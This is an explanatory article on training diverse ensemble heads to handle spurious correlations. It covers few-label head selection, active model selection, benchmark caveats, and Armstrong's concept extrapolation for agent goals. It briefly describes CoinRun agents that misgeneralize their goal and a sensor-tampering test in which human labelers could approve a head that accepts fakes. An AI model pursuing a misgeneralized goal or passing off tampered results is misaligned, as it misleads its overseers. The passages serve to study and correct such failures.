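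The bound is also higher than necessary because it allows for a separate error in each head's accuracy, although all the heads are scored on the same examples. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the difference between the best head and each rival gives (2/g²) ln((N − 1)/d) instead, which is 38 labels for two heads and 95 for a hundred.

If one head is always right, even fewer labels are enough. In the cow and camel example, the animal head is always right and the ground head is wrong on 25% of target photographs, so g = 0.25 and the original bound is 141 labels. But the designers need only one photograph on which the heads disagree. Eleven random photographs from a large collection with these proportions will include one about 96% of the time.

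### Labeling the most disputed inputs

Most of those 11 labels are wasted, because labeling a photograph on which the heads agree can't change their ranking. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, checked this in 108 comparisons of four or eight classifiers on nine datasets. Labeling every input on which at least two classifiers disagreed, about 21% of the data on average, identified the most accurate classifier in all 108 comparisons.

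DivDis ranks the target inputs by the total distance between the heads' predictions:

s(x) = Σ_{i≠j} |fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)|

where fᵢ(x) is the probability that head i gives to "cow". The designers label the m inputs with the highest scores and choose the head that gets the most of them right. If one head gives a photograph a 95% chance of being a cow and the other gives it 10%, the score is 1.7, since the sum counts each pair twice. Probabilities of 60% and 40% give a score of 0.4, and a photograph on which both heads are undecided scores zero.

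With four confident heads, a two-two split scores 8 and a three-one split scores 6, so the formula favors even splits, much like query by committee. But DivDis picks all m inputs at once. If the top 16 all divide the four heads into the same two pairs, labeling them can't show which head in the better pair is best. Requesting one label at a time and reranking the inputs without the rejected heads would avoid this.

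With two heads and two classes, exactly one head is right on each input where they disagree. If one head is right on every target input, a single label on one of those disputed inputs identifies that head. With more heads, each label eliminates all the heads that got that input wrong, so seven labels could be enough for a hundred heads if each label eliminates about half of those that remain. With more than two classes, two heads that disagree can both be wrong, in which case the label doesn't help choose between them.

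In the experiment with digits and vehicles, one label for the most disputed image was enough to find the better head, and so were labels for 32 randomly chosen images. DivDis's accuracy on these target images was only somewhat above 75%, so even the better head made mistakes. If the digit head is right half the time and the two heads disagree on half of the images, the label of a randomly chosen disputed image would match the better head's prediction only about 75% of the time. Under the same assumptions, using 32 randomly chosen images would lead to the wrong head only about 2% of the time. The better head was presumably more reliable on the top-ranked image than on a random disputed one, because both heads are confident on that image.

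Lee and colleagues used Waterbirds and CelebA with complete correlations to compare DivDis, which uses target labels to select a head, with two methods that train on those labels. One method added labeled examples from the mismatched groups to ordinary training, and the other, Deep Feature Reweighting, retrained the last layer on a balanced set. DivDis with four labels had higher worst-group accuracy than either method with 128. Even with random labels, it was substantially more efficient than both.

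A large difference is plausible, because choosing between two heads takes one yes-or-no answer, while retraining a last layer means fitting many weights. But the comparison tested more than selection, because DivDis had also trained on unlabeled target images that the other methods did not use. Those methods had a different advantage, because they used mismatched or balanced examples that only someone who knew the groups could supply.

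### When the labels mislead

Suppose each head mixes two rules, relying partly on the animal and partly on the ground, so that head A is right on 70% of the disputed photographs and head B on the other 30%. Selecting a head using one randomly chosen disputed label then gives B 30% of the time. With five labels this falls to 16%, and with 16, the number DivDis usually uses, to about 5%. But more labels can only help identify the better head, and neither head follows the animal rule. A's score of about 11 out of 16 would reveal this.

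**Junk and hard questions.** Scores near half can also mean that the questions have no good answer. A photograph might contain no animal, or one too distant to identify. Searching for disagreement tends to turn up such inputs, and some measures of disagreement make this worse. A common measure ranks inputs by the entropy of the heads' average prediction, which is highest when the average is evenly divided. The average can be evenly divided because confident heads split or because every head is unsure.

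*Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams et al., 2024) links this to the "noisy TV problem", in which an agent fixates on uncertainty it can't resolve. The BALD measure subtracts each head's own uncertainty, so it gives a low score to inputs that leave all the heads unsure. DivDis's formula does the same, although confident heads can still disagree about a meaningless picture.

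Having two people label each disputed input helps show whether the inputs are junk or the heads are mixed. The two people disagree on junk inputs or cannot label them. If they agree and every head still makes many mistakes, the heads are probably mixed.

Agreement between people does not prevent them from choosing the wrong head if they all make the same mistake as that head. In the test of ACE with tampered sensors, anyone who saw only the sensor readings would label a fake as a success and choose the wrong head. Someone would have to check the result of the job in another way to find the mistake.

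The top-ranked inputs may be a biased sample that contains only one kind of dispute. If the three highest-ranked photographs all show cows on sand, a head that predicts "cow" for every mismatched photograph gets all three right, but it will mislabel camels on grass. Two warning signs are labels that all belong to the same class and a head that does much better on the top-ranked inputs than on a random sample of disputed ones. Labeling further down the same ranking may repeat the error, so some of the inputs to label should be chosen at random from the disputed ones.

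Querying the most disputed inputs doesn't always save labels. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn et al., 2025) compared selection methods on 26 tasks with between 9 and 240 candidate models each. One method always labeled the input with the highest entropy in the models' average prediction. Each method was scored by how far the accuracy of its chosen model fell short of the best model's, summed over the first 100 labels. By this measure, labeling disputed inputs did worse than labeling random ones on 14 of the 26 tasks. It was about 31 times better on one task and almost four times worse on another. The candidates were ordinary models, not heads trained to disagree, and the entropy measure has the weakness described above. The results are still a reason to label some random inputs when there are many candidates.

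### Newer methods for choosing among many models

*Active model selection* tries to find the best of many existing models using few labels. *All models are wrong, some are useful* (Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues, 2024) assigns each model a probability of being the best. After each label, the method multiplies this probability by 1 − ε if the model was right and by ε if it was wrong, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. It next requests the label that should most reduce uncertainty about which model is best.

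Here ε is an assumed error rate for the best model, so no candidate has to be exactly right. If ε is 10%, one disputed label changes the odds between two heads by a factor of nine. Okanovic and colleagues found that a factor this large can put too much weight on a few labels, even when the best model's error rate is 10%, and that larger values of ε often worked better. With ε = 40%, the factor is only 1.5, so reaching odds of 25 to 1 takes eight consecutive labels favoring the same head instead of two. Across 18 collections of models, the method found the best model with up to 94% fewer labels than the strongest alternative method.

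CODA, the method of Kay and colleagues, estimates how often each model confuses each pair of classes. It first treats the models' combined predictions as provisional labels, then corrects its estimates as real labels arrive. It did best on 18 of the 26 tasks, and on more than half of them it found a model within one percentage point of the best with fewer than 25 labels.

Provisional labels of this kind could be a poor starting point for a diversified ensemble. If most heads follow the ground, the combined predictions will too, and CODA would start out biased toward the wrong rule. Its worst failures came from a related problem. On CoLA, a language task, it did six times worse than random labeling because it overestimated how balanced the classes were and ended up favoring a model that always gave the same answer. On CivilComments, a toxic comment detection task, the model with the best overall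 accuracy was right on 98% of the common class but only 54% of the rare one. Designers who care about worst-group accuracy should therefore select for it directly, which requires labels from every group.

*Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2026) applies active selection to language models. Its method needed 15% to 82% fewer labels than the strongest alternative on each of 23 datasets. On 17 of them, the strongest alternative was to label the inputs with the lowest agreement, so the basic idea behind DivDis's ranking remains competitive. *Which LLM to pick?* (2026) covers inputs that arrive one at a time and reports savings of up to 72%. *AgentSSL* (2026) still describes selection without a large labeled validation set as an open challenge. Savings like these could matter for an ensemble with dozens of heads, but an ensemble with two leaves little room for them.

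### Picking, reweighting, averaging and abstaining

Designers can keep more than one head. The table compares the options for the 20 target photographs when one head classifies by the animal, the other classifies by the ground, and both are fully confident.

| | Labels needed first | Result on 20 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| **Pick the animal head** | 1 | 20 correct |
| **Reweight the heads** | 1 | 20 correct, 5 of them with 73% confidence |
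| **Average the heads equally** | 0 | 15 correct, 5 undecided |
| **Abstain on disagreement** | 0 | 15 correct, 5 referred to a person |

The reweighting row uses HyRe, the method of Lee, Williams and colleagues, which is mainly for adapting models of human preferences to individual users. It gives each head a weight proportional to

exp(−number of mistakes / τ)

where a low τ puts almost all the weight on the head with the fewest mistakes and a high τ comes close to equal averaging. After one disputed label, with τ = 1, the animal head has 73% of the weight and the ground head 27%. With two confident heads and two classes, the heavier head always decides the answer, so reweighting differs from picking only in its confidence. With more heads, several good ones can outvote a head that was lucky on a few labels.

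The gain over picking one head is modest. In a test with 100 heads and 20 labels, accuracy was 93.7% at τ = 1, compared with 92.9% both for a setting close to picking one head and for one close to equal averaging. With a single label, the setting close to picking one head was slightly better than τ = 1, but the difference was within the margin of error. How the labels were chosen also made little difference. After 40 labels, accuracy was 88.8% with randomly chosen labels and between 89.0% and 89.8% with actively chosen ones.

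Counting mistakes also makes HyRe less sensitive to wrong labels than using cross-entropy. If a good head gives a wrong label a probability of 0.1%, cross-entropy divides the head's weight by 1,000 relative to a head with no loss, while counting one mistake divides it by only 2.7.

On four datasets with natural changes in the data, including wildlife photographs and satellite images, HyRe did no better than equal averaging. Lee, Williams and colleagues suspect that their heads, which they had not trained to disagree, didn't cover the behavior these datasets required. HyRe's weights also can't be negative, so if every head relies partly on the ground in the same direction, every weighted average will too. Project and Probe can subtract one direction from another, so it is better suited to heads that mix rules.

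Giving every member's prediction equal weight leaves the ensemble undecided on photographs where the members disagree. Pagliardini and colleagues consider this useful because a flat average is a warning that the input is unfamiliar. They suggest averaging the ensemble, or selecting one member if labels from the new task are available.

Designers can have the system abstain whenever the heads disagree and refer the input to a person. If one head always gives the intended answer, every unanimous answer is correct, even if nobody knows which head it is. The drawback is that people must keep answering questions. At a mix rate of 25%, 1,000 photographs lead to 250 referrals, while picking a head might take one label. Designers can combine the two methods by abstaining at first and using the answer to each referral to drop the heads that were wrong. If one of two heads is exactly right, the first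 referral identifies it. If both are partly wrong, further referrals will reveal this, and the designers can continue to abstain.

A head may also abstain by itself when its confidence is low. Choosing between heads that do this takes many more labels, because two heads can give the same answers but differ in which ones they are confident about. The better head is less confident when it is wrong, and finding it can require labels on inputs where all the heads agree. When Kuboyama scored classifiers on how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, labeling all the disputed inputs settled none of the 108 comparisons. Even the smallest set of labels that would have settled each comparison, which is known only in hindsight, averaged 56% to 57% of the data.

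A cautious agent chooses an action that scores reasonably well under every candidate goal. Suppose action A scores 1.0 under one goal and 0.3 under the other, while action B scores 0.6 under both. A has the higher average, 0.65 against 0.6, but a cautious agent takes B because its worst score is higher. If no action is acceptable under every goal, the agent has to stop or ask.

An agent that has learned only one goal can have difficulty knowing when to ask for help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studied CoinRun agents that could ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. The results suggest that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all, so a rule that uses that state to decide when to ask may fail to detect that the coin has moved. If an ensemble had one head for the coin and another for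 the right-hand end of the level, the heads would disagree when the coin moved, and a person could identify the intended goal with a single choice.

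## Reading the benchmark results

A published accuracy score for DivDis or D-BAT depends on the network, the unlabeled data, the tuning and how the final predictor is selected, as well as on the training objective, so scores for the same method on the same benchmark can differ widely. On Waterbirds, Pagliardini and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 88.7% for D-BAT, while Daniels and colleagues later measured 60.2%.

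### The benchmarks and their unlabeled data

The table describes the benchmarks as Lee and colleagues used them.

| Benchmark | Intended feature | Spurious feature | Unlabeled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Waterbirds** | Type of bird | Land or water background | Validation images |
| **CelebA** | Blond hair | Gender | Validation images |
| **MultiNLI** | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | Negation words such as "never" | Validation sentences |
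| **MNIST-CIFAR** | Car or truck | Handwritten zero or one | Random pairs of digits and vehicles |
| **Camelyon17** | Tumor or normal tissue | Differences between hospitals | Images from a hospital outside the source data |
| **Chest X-rays (CXR-14)** | Collapsed lung | Chest drain, a treatment for it | Validation images, half of them with a drain |

The versions marked "CC" (complete correlation) omit every training example on which the two features conflict but leave the target data unchanged. According to the group counts in *SAGE* (2026), 599 of the 1,199 Waterbirds validation images have a mismatched background. The unlabeled set therefore has a mix rate of 50%, the rate that suits DivDis best.

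*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) uses the same pictures differently. Its unlabeled set contains only the 56 training images of water birds on land, and its test images also show only water birds on land. Its scores are not comparable with those from Lee and colleagues, although both setups are called Waterbirds.

The name "CelebA-CC" is also ambiguous. Daniels and colleagues use it for a task based on hair color and gender. Lee and colleagues use it for four tasks based on other pairs of features, such as whether the mouth is slightly open (intended) and whether the person wears lipstick (spurious).

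### The original results

The table gives the worst-group accuracies that Lee and colleagues published for the CC tasks. Random guessing would score 33.3% on MultiNLI-CC, which has three classes, and 50% on the other tasks.

| Task (intended / spurious feature) | Ordinary training | JTT | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Waterbirds-CC** | 7.0% | 26.5% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| **CelebA-CC-1 (open mouth / lipstick)** | 57.0% | 51.2% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
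| **CelebA-CC-2 (attractive / smiling)** | 41.1% | 59.8% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| **CelebA-CC-3 (wavy hair / high cheekbones)** | 71.9% | 34.0% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| **CelebA-CC-4 (heavy makeup / big lips)** | 23.0% | 49.3% | 21.7% | 73.5% |
| **MultiNLI-CC** | 22.8% | 40.5% | 39.8% | 71.5% |

A second table in the same paper gives lower JTT scores for the first two CelebA tasks, apparently because someone entered two figures one column too far to the right. DivDis leads on those tasks with either set of figures.

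DivDis did best on five of the six tasks. On Waterbirds-CC it beat ordinary training by 75 points, but ordinary training's score of 7.0% was unusually low. In the same paper, an ensemble of two independently trained networks reached 34.8% on this task. Benoit and colleagues measured 30.1% for ordinary training, and Kirichenko and colleagues measured 38.4%. Against the highest of these figures, DivDis would still have a large lead of 44 points.

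On CelebA-CC-3, DivDis did worse than ordinary training, which averaged 87.0%, so the network seems to have relied more on wavy hair than on cheekbones even without a disagreement loss. In that case, the loss has little to correct and can move a good head away from the intended rule.

The CC tasks are also artificial because they leave out useful data that was available. On ordinary Waterbirds, which keeps the 240 mismatched images, JTT reached 86.7%, more than DivDis achieved without them. Designers who have such images should use them, and the CC results are relevant to those who have none.

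Lee and colleagues also tested DivDis on the ordinary versions of Waterbirds and CelebA. They copied the other methods' scores from the paper that introduced JTT. The other methods include CVaR DRO, which trains on the examples with the highest loss, and LfF, which trains a second network mainly on examples that conflict with the first network's bias. Each method has two worst-group scores. One uses settings tuned for worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels, and the other uses settings tuned for average accuracy.

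| Worst-group accuracy | CVaR DRO | LfF | JTT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Waterbirds, tuned for worst group** | 75.9% | 78.0% | 86.7% | 85.6% |
| **Waterbirds, tuned for average** | 62.0% | 44.1% | 62.5% | 81.0% |
| **CelebA, tuned for worst group** | 64.4% | 77.2% | 81.1% | 55.0% |
| **CelebA, tuned for average** | 36.1% | 24.4% | 40.6% | 55.0% |

DivDis was best on both datasets when nobody used group labels for tuning. With group labels, it came close to JTT on Waterbirds but was 26 points behind on CelebA.

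The group counts may explain why CelebA was so difficult for DivDis. Its training set contains 71,629 women who are not blond, so a classifier that uses only gender would get 45% of the training faces wrong, which puts it far outside the near-optimal set. The rule that competes with "blond" is "blond woman", which is wrong only on the 1,387 blond men, or 0.9% of the training faces. The two rules also differ on only 0.9% of the validation faces. If the validation faces were the unlabeled data here too, two heads that followed these rules would have to disagree on about 25% of them to bring their mutual information to zero. The objective would therefore push at least one head toward a worse rule. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that DivDis will not produce diverse heads when only one function can fit the training data.

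### Hospital images and chest X-rays

Camelyon17 and the chest X-rays are closer to practical use because nobody constructed their spurious features. The standard comparison on Camelyon17 is 90.4% for DivDis against 93.1% for D-BAT, but the two methods used different unlabeled data to get these results.

| Camelyon17 | Source of the unlabeled images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **DivDis** | Validation hospital | 90.4% ± 1.8 |
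| **D-BAT** | Validation hospital | 88.8% ± 1.4 |
| **D-BAT** | Test hospital | 93.1% ± 0.3 |

With unlabeled images from the validation hospital, the two methods' scores are too close to rank. Both beat the 80.3% that Pagliardini and colleagues measured for ordinary training. Unlabeled data alone does not seem to explain the gain, since the five other methods listed by Lee and colleagues also used unlabeled images and scored between 67.7% and 86.7%.

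In the X-ray data, the important patients are those without a drain, because doctors have not yet treated them. The measure is AUC, the probability that the model scores a random X-ray of a collapsed lung higher than a random X-ray without one.

| AUC | All patients | Collapsed lung with drain | Collapsed lung without drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary training** | 0.828 | 0.904 | 0.717 |
| **Pseudo-labels** | 0.835 | 0.904 | 0.721 |
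| **DivDis** | 0.836 | 0.902 | 0.737 |

DivDis improved the ranking for untreated patients by only 0.020, and it remained far less accurate for them than for treated patients. The unlabeled images were chosen so that half showed a drain, which required someone to know which images had drains. A hospital that did not suspect that drains could mislead the model could not have prepared that set.

### A later rerun on Waterbirds

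Daniels and colleagues ran ACE, DivDis and D-BAT on the ordinary version of Waterbirds, three times each. They also trained one head on labels for the background instead of the bird, which gives the methods more information than they normally have.

| Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Worst group | Worst group, with background labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ACE, bound of 50%** | 92.8% | 70.9% ± 2.3 | 75.6% ± 7.0 |
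| **DivDis** | 91.0% | 67.7% ± 8.1 | 66.9% ± 3.2 |
| **ACE, bound of 10%** | 88.9% | 53.9% ± 12.8 | 54.3% ± 8.8 |
| **Ordinary training** | 84.7% | 51.1% ± 10.2 | |
| **D-BAT** | 60.2% | 33.1% ± 23.4 | 50.3% ± 5.4 |

ACE and DivDis differ by 3.2 points in worst-group accuracy. If the ± figures are standard deviations over the three runs, the standard error of that difference is almost five points, so the experiment does not establish which method is better. The paper's main text describes ACE's worst-group accuracy as substantially higher, but the caption describes the two as comparable.

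DivDis scored 13 to 18 points lower here than in the original paper, and a likely cause is the training setup. The selection step can't be the reason, because Daniels and colleagues used the true test labels to match heads to rules, which could only raise the score. Ordinary training also did poorly in this rerun, at 51.1%, compared with 68.8% in the work of Izmailov and colleagues and 74.9% in that of Kirichenko and colleagues. The gain over ordinary training, about 17 points for DivDis and 20 for ACE, is therefore more informative than the scores.

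For D-BAT, the two papers differ in almost every setting.

| D-BAT on Waterbirds | Pagliardini and colleagues | Daniels and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Weight of the disagreement term** | 0.0001 | 0.15 |
| **Passes through the training data** | 300 | About 2.5 per model |
| **Basis for tuning the weight** | Accuracy on labeled validation images | Loss on held-out data without target labels, using Waterbirds-CC |
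| **Basis for choosing the predictor** | Accuracy on labeled validation images | True test labels |
| **Average accuracy** | 88.7% | 60.2% |

A weight 1,500 times as large would be especially harmful on ordinary Waterbirds, where ordinary training already gets 84.7% of the birds right. A second model that disagrees with the first on most images has to get most birds wrong. When Daniels and colleagues trained the first model on background labels, it became a purer background classifier, and D-BAT's average accuracy rose to 89.6%. The 33.1% result therefore comes from D-BAT with a strong weight and an unsuitable first model. It is still a fair warning to designers who lack the target labels to find a better weight.

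### Tuning and stopping rules

Tuning JTT for average accuracy, without changing the method, lowered its worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 81.1% to 40.6%. So which labels each method had deserves as much attention as the ranking.

Lee and colleagues argue that DivDis can be tuned without target labels. They tried 16 combinations of its two weights on Waterbirds and found that those with higher accuracy on held-out source data also had higher worst-group accuracy on target data. Daniels and colleagues object that when the shortcut is completely correlated with the label, a head that follows the shortcut has perfect source accuracy. In their experiments on five such datasets, the source loss did not predict how well DivDis would do. Both findings are probably correct. Lee and colleagues used ordinary Waterbirds, where the background suggests the wrong label in 5% of the source images, so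 a head that uses the background loses source accuracy. A completely correlated dataset has no such images, so source accuracy is not a reliable guide for tuning on it.

Daniels and colleagues tuned their own experiments using the sum of the source loss and the target loss on held-out data. For ACE, this sum tracked test accuracy almost perfectly. For DivDis and D-BAT, it did so only when the mix rate was close to the one their objectives assume. It worked so badly for D-BAT on ordinary Waterbirds that the researchers used source accuracy to decide when to stop training. The tuning rule therefore favors ACE, but it uses only information that designers would have.

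ACE had another advantage in the main comparison. The researchers set equal bounds for the disagreement groups on the three simple datasets and ranked all the groups together on the three realistic ones. The per-dataset results in their appendix show that this choice matters considerably and that the assignment they used worked better. A designer making this choice would have to guess how balanced the groups are in unlabeled data.

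Recent papers on spurious correlations often use group labels to choose the final model, even when the methods are supposed to work without them. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) saves each model at several points in training and, for every method, keeps the version with the best worst-group accuracy. This makes the comparison fair across methods, but it raises all the scores above what someone without group labels would get. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) is clearer because it sorts methods by whether they use group labels in training, only for validation, or not at all.

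Automatic group labels may not be good enough to replace human ones. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) tested labels from SpRAy, a tool that searches for spurious features by analyzing a model's explanations. On one dataset, validation scores based on these labels had no meaningful relationship to test scores, so using those validation scores to select a model was about as good as picking one at random.

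### Oracle selection and larger models

*Oracle selection* means reporting the best predictor in the ensemble as judged by the true test labels. Rubinstein and colleagues write it as

m* = argmax over m of Acc(f_m, test data)

where f_m is the m-th predictor. The result answers a useful question, namely whether the ensemble contains a good predictor at all. As an estimate of accuracy in deployment it is too high, because it assumes that the designers always pick the right predictor. Suppose one head gets 90% of the disputed inputs right and the other gets 10%. The oracle score is 90%, but a designer who picks a head at random will get 50% on average.

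Choosing the highest score also tends to overstate accuracy, because that score is partly luck. The group of water birds on land has 642 test images, so the measured accuracy of a head that is right 70% of the time has a standard error of 1.8 points. If two heads are equally good and make independent mistakes, the higher score will be about one point too high on average, and with 50 such heads the highest will be about four points too high.

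This inflation is probably small for DivDis with two heads, because 16 labels are usually enough to find the better head. It grows with the size of the ensemble and the number of test sets, since a different predictor can score best on each test set.

Rubinstein and colleagues used oracle selection in a larger test. They trained ensembles of five models on ImageNet, changing only the last two layers of a large pretrained vision transformer. DivDis and a parallel version of D-BAT received ImageNet-R, the collection of drawings and other renditions, as unlabeled data. ImageNet-A contains difficult photographs, and the last two columns use artificially corrupted images.

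| Best member by true test labels | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Mild corruption | Severe corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Single model** | 37.9% | 44.7% | 75.6% | 38.5% |
| **Ordinary ensemble, varied settings** | 38.5% | 45.4% | 77.4% | 40.7% |
| **DivDis** | 35.8% | 40.8% | 77.2% | 40.2% |
| **D-BAT, parallel** | 36.6% | 44.3% | 77.3% | 40.4% |

An ordinary ensemble whose members differed in settings such as the learning rate did best in every column. DivDis and D-BAT did worse than a single model on ImageNet-R, even though they had trained on unlabeled images from that dataset and their best member was chosen using the test labels.

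This counts against using the methods on large general datasets without further work, but it is weak evidence about the idea of training models to disagree. On mildly corrupted images, the five members of either ensemble gave an average of 1.04 different answers per image, so the training had hardly made them disagree. ImageNet also has no known complete correlation. With 1,000 classes and over a million varied photographs, the source labels may already rule out most shortcuts that would matter on the test sets.

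Other recent papers test different remedies on the same benchmarks. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) removes the mismatched groups from the Waterbirds and CelebA training data, as Lee and colleagues did. Its comparison includes ordinary training, JTT, LfF and Chroma-VAE, but none of the disagreement methods. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) compares ways of keeping several versions of a model different while they adapt to unlabeled test inputs. A gradient-based method did best on four datasets, including Waterbirds and ImageNet-R, but the scores are averages over five runs and do not show performance on the worst group.

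### A checklist for reported scores

These questions help a reader judge a reported score:

1. Who chose the predictor, and with how many labels? Lee and colleagues normally used 16. Pagliardini and colleagues used the labeled validation set, which has 1,199 images for Waterbirds.
2. What tuned the settings and decided when to stop? If the answer involves target labels or group labels, a designer without them should expect a lower score. *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* (2026) uses completely correlated training data but *balanced* validation data, so anyone who tunes on the validation labels can see which models use the shortcut.
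3. Did the unlabeled data come from the test set or the same source? On Camelyon17, unlabeled images from the test hospital were worth about four points to D-BAT.
4. How many seeds did the researchers run, and is the difference larger than the spread between runs? Three is common on Waterbirds, and the D-BAT rerun had a spread of 23 points.
5. Is the score an average or a worst-group accuracy? With the proportions of the Waterbirds validation set, a classifier that got every water bird on land wrong and everything else right would average 88.9%, slightly more than the 88.7% for D-BAT.
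6. Did the researchers run the competing methods themselves? In *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026), they copied the scores from the original papers where they could. Copied scores may reflect another network or more generous tuning.

### Harder kinds of ambiguity

The CC tasks show that when the source data contain no counterexamples to the shortcut, ordinary training and reweighting usually produce models that rely on it, while two heads trained to disagree can often recover the other rule. Benoit and colleagues also found large gains on Waterbirds-CC with both DivDis and D-BAT, so the effect doesn't depend on one group's code.

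But these tasks make the search easy. The researchers knew there were two rules and trained two heads. The unlabeled images included many on which the rules conflict, and anyone could label a disputed image by looking at it. Performance fell even on the modestly harder four-block images, where DivDis with four heads fully recovered only the digit.

Results also depend on the type of spurious feature. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* describes the spurious signals in Waterbirds and CelebA as simple and strongly shifting, which favors methods that try to remove them. Subtler changes spread over many features, as in collections of images from different domains, may not meet the conditions that make removal tractable.

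Success on one benchmark may not carry over even to another of the same kind. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one benchmark often did poorly on another and that some benchmarks did not measure performance meaningfully. They recommend choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to the problem at hand. None of the image tasks is very similar to a problem where the candidate rules differ in something less visible than a background, such as whether an answer is true or merely convincing.

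A better test would at least check that a method can find either rule. Daniels and colleagues noticed that DivDis recovered the intended feature more accurately than the spurious one on Waterbirds and CelebA, although the source labels support both equally. Its scores may partly reflect this unexplained preference. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) includes a reversed version of completely correlated Waterbirds, in which the background is the intended feature and the bird is spurious. A method that does well only because networks favor birds would fail the reversed task. Invariance Pair Guidance uses 124 pairs of examples to show the model what to ignore, so designers must know the spurious feature in advance.

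Sampling from a larger model does not necessarily produce the alternatives. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) gave language models programming tasks with ambiguous descriptions and sampled several programs for each. For 50% to 73% of the ambiguous tasks from one benchmark, depending on the model and the version of the tasks, all ten programs behaved the same way. The instructions were ambiguous here, not the training data, but the practical problem is similar because a designer who looked for disagreement among the ten programs would have concluded that the description was clear.

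## Applying the method to an agent's goal: concept extrapolation and CoinRun

Stuart Armstrong, a former senior researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed that an agent whose rewards fit more than one goal should form several hypotheses about what its reward was for. A person could then choose one of those goals, or the agent could pursue them all. Armstrong co-founded the company Aligned AI on this idea in 2022, and the company tested it in the video game CoinRun in 2023.

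### Model splintering and concept extrapolation

Designers define goals using concepts that work in familiar situations. These concepts can fail in a new situation, for example because two features that always occurred together no longer do. Armstrong calls this *model splintering*. *Concept extrapolation* means extending the old concept to the new situation.

In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an AXRP podcast interview by Daniel Filan, Armstrong uses the history of physics to show that a concept may have one reasonable extrapolation, several, or none. Energy meant something slightly different after relativity than before it, but the new concept clearly continues the old one. Temperature has two successors, the physicists' definition in terms of energy and entropy and the everyday sense of how hot or cold something feels. Air and fire, as the ancient Greeks used them to explain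 nature, have no real successor.

Armstrong's post *Technical model refinement formalism* defines a model as a set of features, a set of environments and a probability distribution. For a gas, the features could be pressure, volume and temperature, with probabilities that follow the ideal gas law. A more detailed model might describe individual atoms. To compare the two, Armstrong translates the atomic model's probabilities back into pressure, volume and temperature. If they match the old probabilities exactly, the new model only adds detail. If they don't, perhaps because the gas contains several kinds of atom, the new model also corrects the old one, and a goal defined with the old features may become ambiguous. Armstrong told Filan that this framework can express any change of concepts, but that it may be useful only as a thinking tool.

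Experiments with images taught him the more practical lesson that the unlabeled data determine which extrapolations are worth considering. In one dataset, each labeled image shows either two zeros or two ones, one digit above the other. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit also predicts the label, so a classifier could use hundreds of features. If the unlabeled images show a zero above a one, the top digit and the bottom digit are the useful features to separate. If they instead combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another, other features are the useful ones to separate.

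Armstrong is mainly interested in *value extrapolation*, which deals with the concepts that goals depend on. His standard example is an AI that has learned its goal from videos of happy people. The hypothesis that fits best is that humans want more such videos, but the correct one is that they want people to be happy. Armstrong expects a system with a good model of the world to find the correct hypothesis without much difficulty, because happy people explain the videos far better than stock prices do, for example. The whole approach depends on this expectation, which he calls a strong belief that he has not proved.

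### The case for a company

Aligned AI launched in February 2022 as a benefit corporation, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Aligned AI*. In *Why I’m co-founding Aligned AI*, Armstrong argued that value extrapolation is necessary for AI alignment and "almost sufficient", because it would let an AI draw correct conclusions from imperfectly defined human data. He wanted the whole industry to be using alignment methods before anyone builds an AI with general human-level abilities. The company would start by selling "alignment as a service" for more limited systems, because he expected businesses to pay for algorithms that become cautious and ask for guidance when their instructions are ambiguous.

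In *We're Aligned AI, AMA*, a public question session in March 2022, Armstrong said the company's goal was scalable solutions that it could distribute to the developers of powerful AI. When asked why Aligned AI was not a charity, his co-founder Rebecca Gorman recalled asking him how alignment research would reach the systems people were building. He had answered that DeepMind and OpenAI would adopt it. She then asked, "But what about everybody else?", and they founded the company in response.

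Several readers of the founding post were skeptical. One asked what had changed to make the problem solvable. Armstrong replied that the problem was central to alignment, so progress on it would not be wasted, and that the team had succeeded in generating some key concepts. Another asked how he would know when he had solved it. He compared the question to asking NASA in 1968 how it could know that a moon landing would work, and listed the evidence he would want:

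- The method works wherever people can test it completely. His example was an AI that successfully runs a school from a list of moral principles.
- It works on the testable parts of harder problems.
- Theory explains how it behaves in extreme situations, and there are strong arguments that the theory is correct.
- Researchers have tried to break it and failed.
- Inspection of the system's internal workings shows what they expected.

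The reader answered that researchers were already aiming for most of these, and doubted that anyone could get a reliable theory of extreme situations. CoinRun can provide evidence only of the first kind, since researchers can test an agent on as many levels as they like.

### Filan's objections

Filan's first objection uses the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions that grows longer almost every day. Any goal could either stay the same or reverse when the record gains its next block. Both versions fit everything observed so far, so goals would seem to splinter constantly. Armstrong agreed that they do and that the number of possible extrapolations is huge and growing. But he is looking only for a useful and acceptable one, and the number of those is not growing rapidly.

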